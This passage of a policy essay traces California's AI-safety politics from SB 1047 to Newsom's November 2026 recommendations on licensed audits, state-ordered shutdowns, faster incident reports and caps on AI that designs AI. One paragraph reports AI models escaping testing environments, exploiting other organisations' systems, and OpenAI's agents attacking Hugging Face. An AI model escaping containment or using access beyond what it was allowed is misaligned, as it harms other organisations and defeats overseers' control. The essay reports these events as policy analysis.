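In 2026 Y Combinator, whose founders' letter had spread the claim that developers could go to jail, supported another Wiener bill, the BASED Act. It would have stopped companies such as Apple and Google from favouring their own products in app stores and search results. Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 1047 alongside Y Combinator, opposed the new bill within minutes of its introduction on 18 March. The bill died in a Senate committee about a month later, after what Wiener called a "tidal wave lobbying effort", according to Jacobs's *Big Tech killed California's anti-self-preferencing bill in a month*.

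Y Combinator's support for the BASED Act is evidence that it did not oppose SB 1047 in 2024 simply because it opposed all regulation of technology. Its startups stood to gain customers if Google had to treat them fairly, whereas SB 1047 offered them nothing and might have left them without free models. But this does not show that a better draft of SB 1047 would have gained the firm's support. Competition rules protect startups from larger rivals, and a safety rule would have had to offer them something comparable.

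In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements. It had already said in 2024 that it preferred federal rules, so the change was in asking for binding ones. Meanwhile, its president had been funding a campaign network that wanted light rules, and it is hard to say whether the company's call or the president's funding better represents what OpenAI would accept.

Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, also left. In mid-October 2026 he distanced himself from the group, and his spokesman said he would not give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats.

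### The old bill and the new incidents

Newsom changed more than anyone on either side. On 18 November 2026 he published the recommendations of the experts he had appointed in September. The recommendations restore most of what he had vetoed in SB 1047 and go further in several places.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, judged in court | Baseline standards that the state sets |
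| Audits | Every year, by an auditor the developer hires | Compulsory, by auditors the state licenses and might assign |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | The same, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
| CalCompute | A plan, if a later budget act paid for it | Money from a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors |
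| AI that designs new AI | Nothing | The state could cap it |

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes most of these proposals. Wiener claimed credit as early as September, when Newsom ordered the work. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Wiener was pleased his 2024 framework was still shaping state policy. The table partly supports his claim. California's officials already had worked-out legal text on shutdown and annual audits, and the arguments over it had exposed its weak points. Jacobs and Weaver described how discontent with a law can encourage people to develop alternatives to it. Here the alternative was a defeated bill, ready for use when people became dissatisfied with the milder law that replaced it. But Li's group and Anthropic's chief executive had also recommended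 outside evaluation, so audits might well have returned without SB 1047.

Officials wanted the text again for reasons outside the bill. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) traced the recommendations to dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Khanna and OpenAI also spoke up after those incidents, two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had asked for rules with an empirical basis, and events had since supplied some of the evidence.

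People with no connection to the California fight moved in the same direction, which is the best reason to attribute most of the shift to events in 2026. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Florida's new Republican governor wanted state AI rules. None of this plausibly depended on SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed two years earlier, and much of it had more to do with electricity bills than with catastrophic risk. Opinion about data centres may change for reasons unrelated to AI safety, so politicians who turned against the industry over them may not be dependable allies for a safety law.

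Newsom also had personal reasons to act. He is widely expected to run for president, and two years after the veto, seeming to side with technology donors was a greater risk for a candidate than annoying them. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that he announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Three days later, he still needed legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). A new grassroots campaign, AI Special Session, was asking Californians to phone their representatives in support of the plan (*Newsom*). The campaign wanted the legislature to cap automated AI research immediately, which Newsom's experts had advised against.
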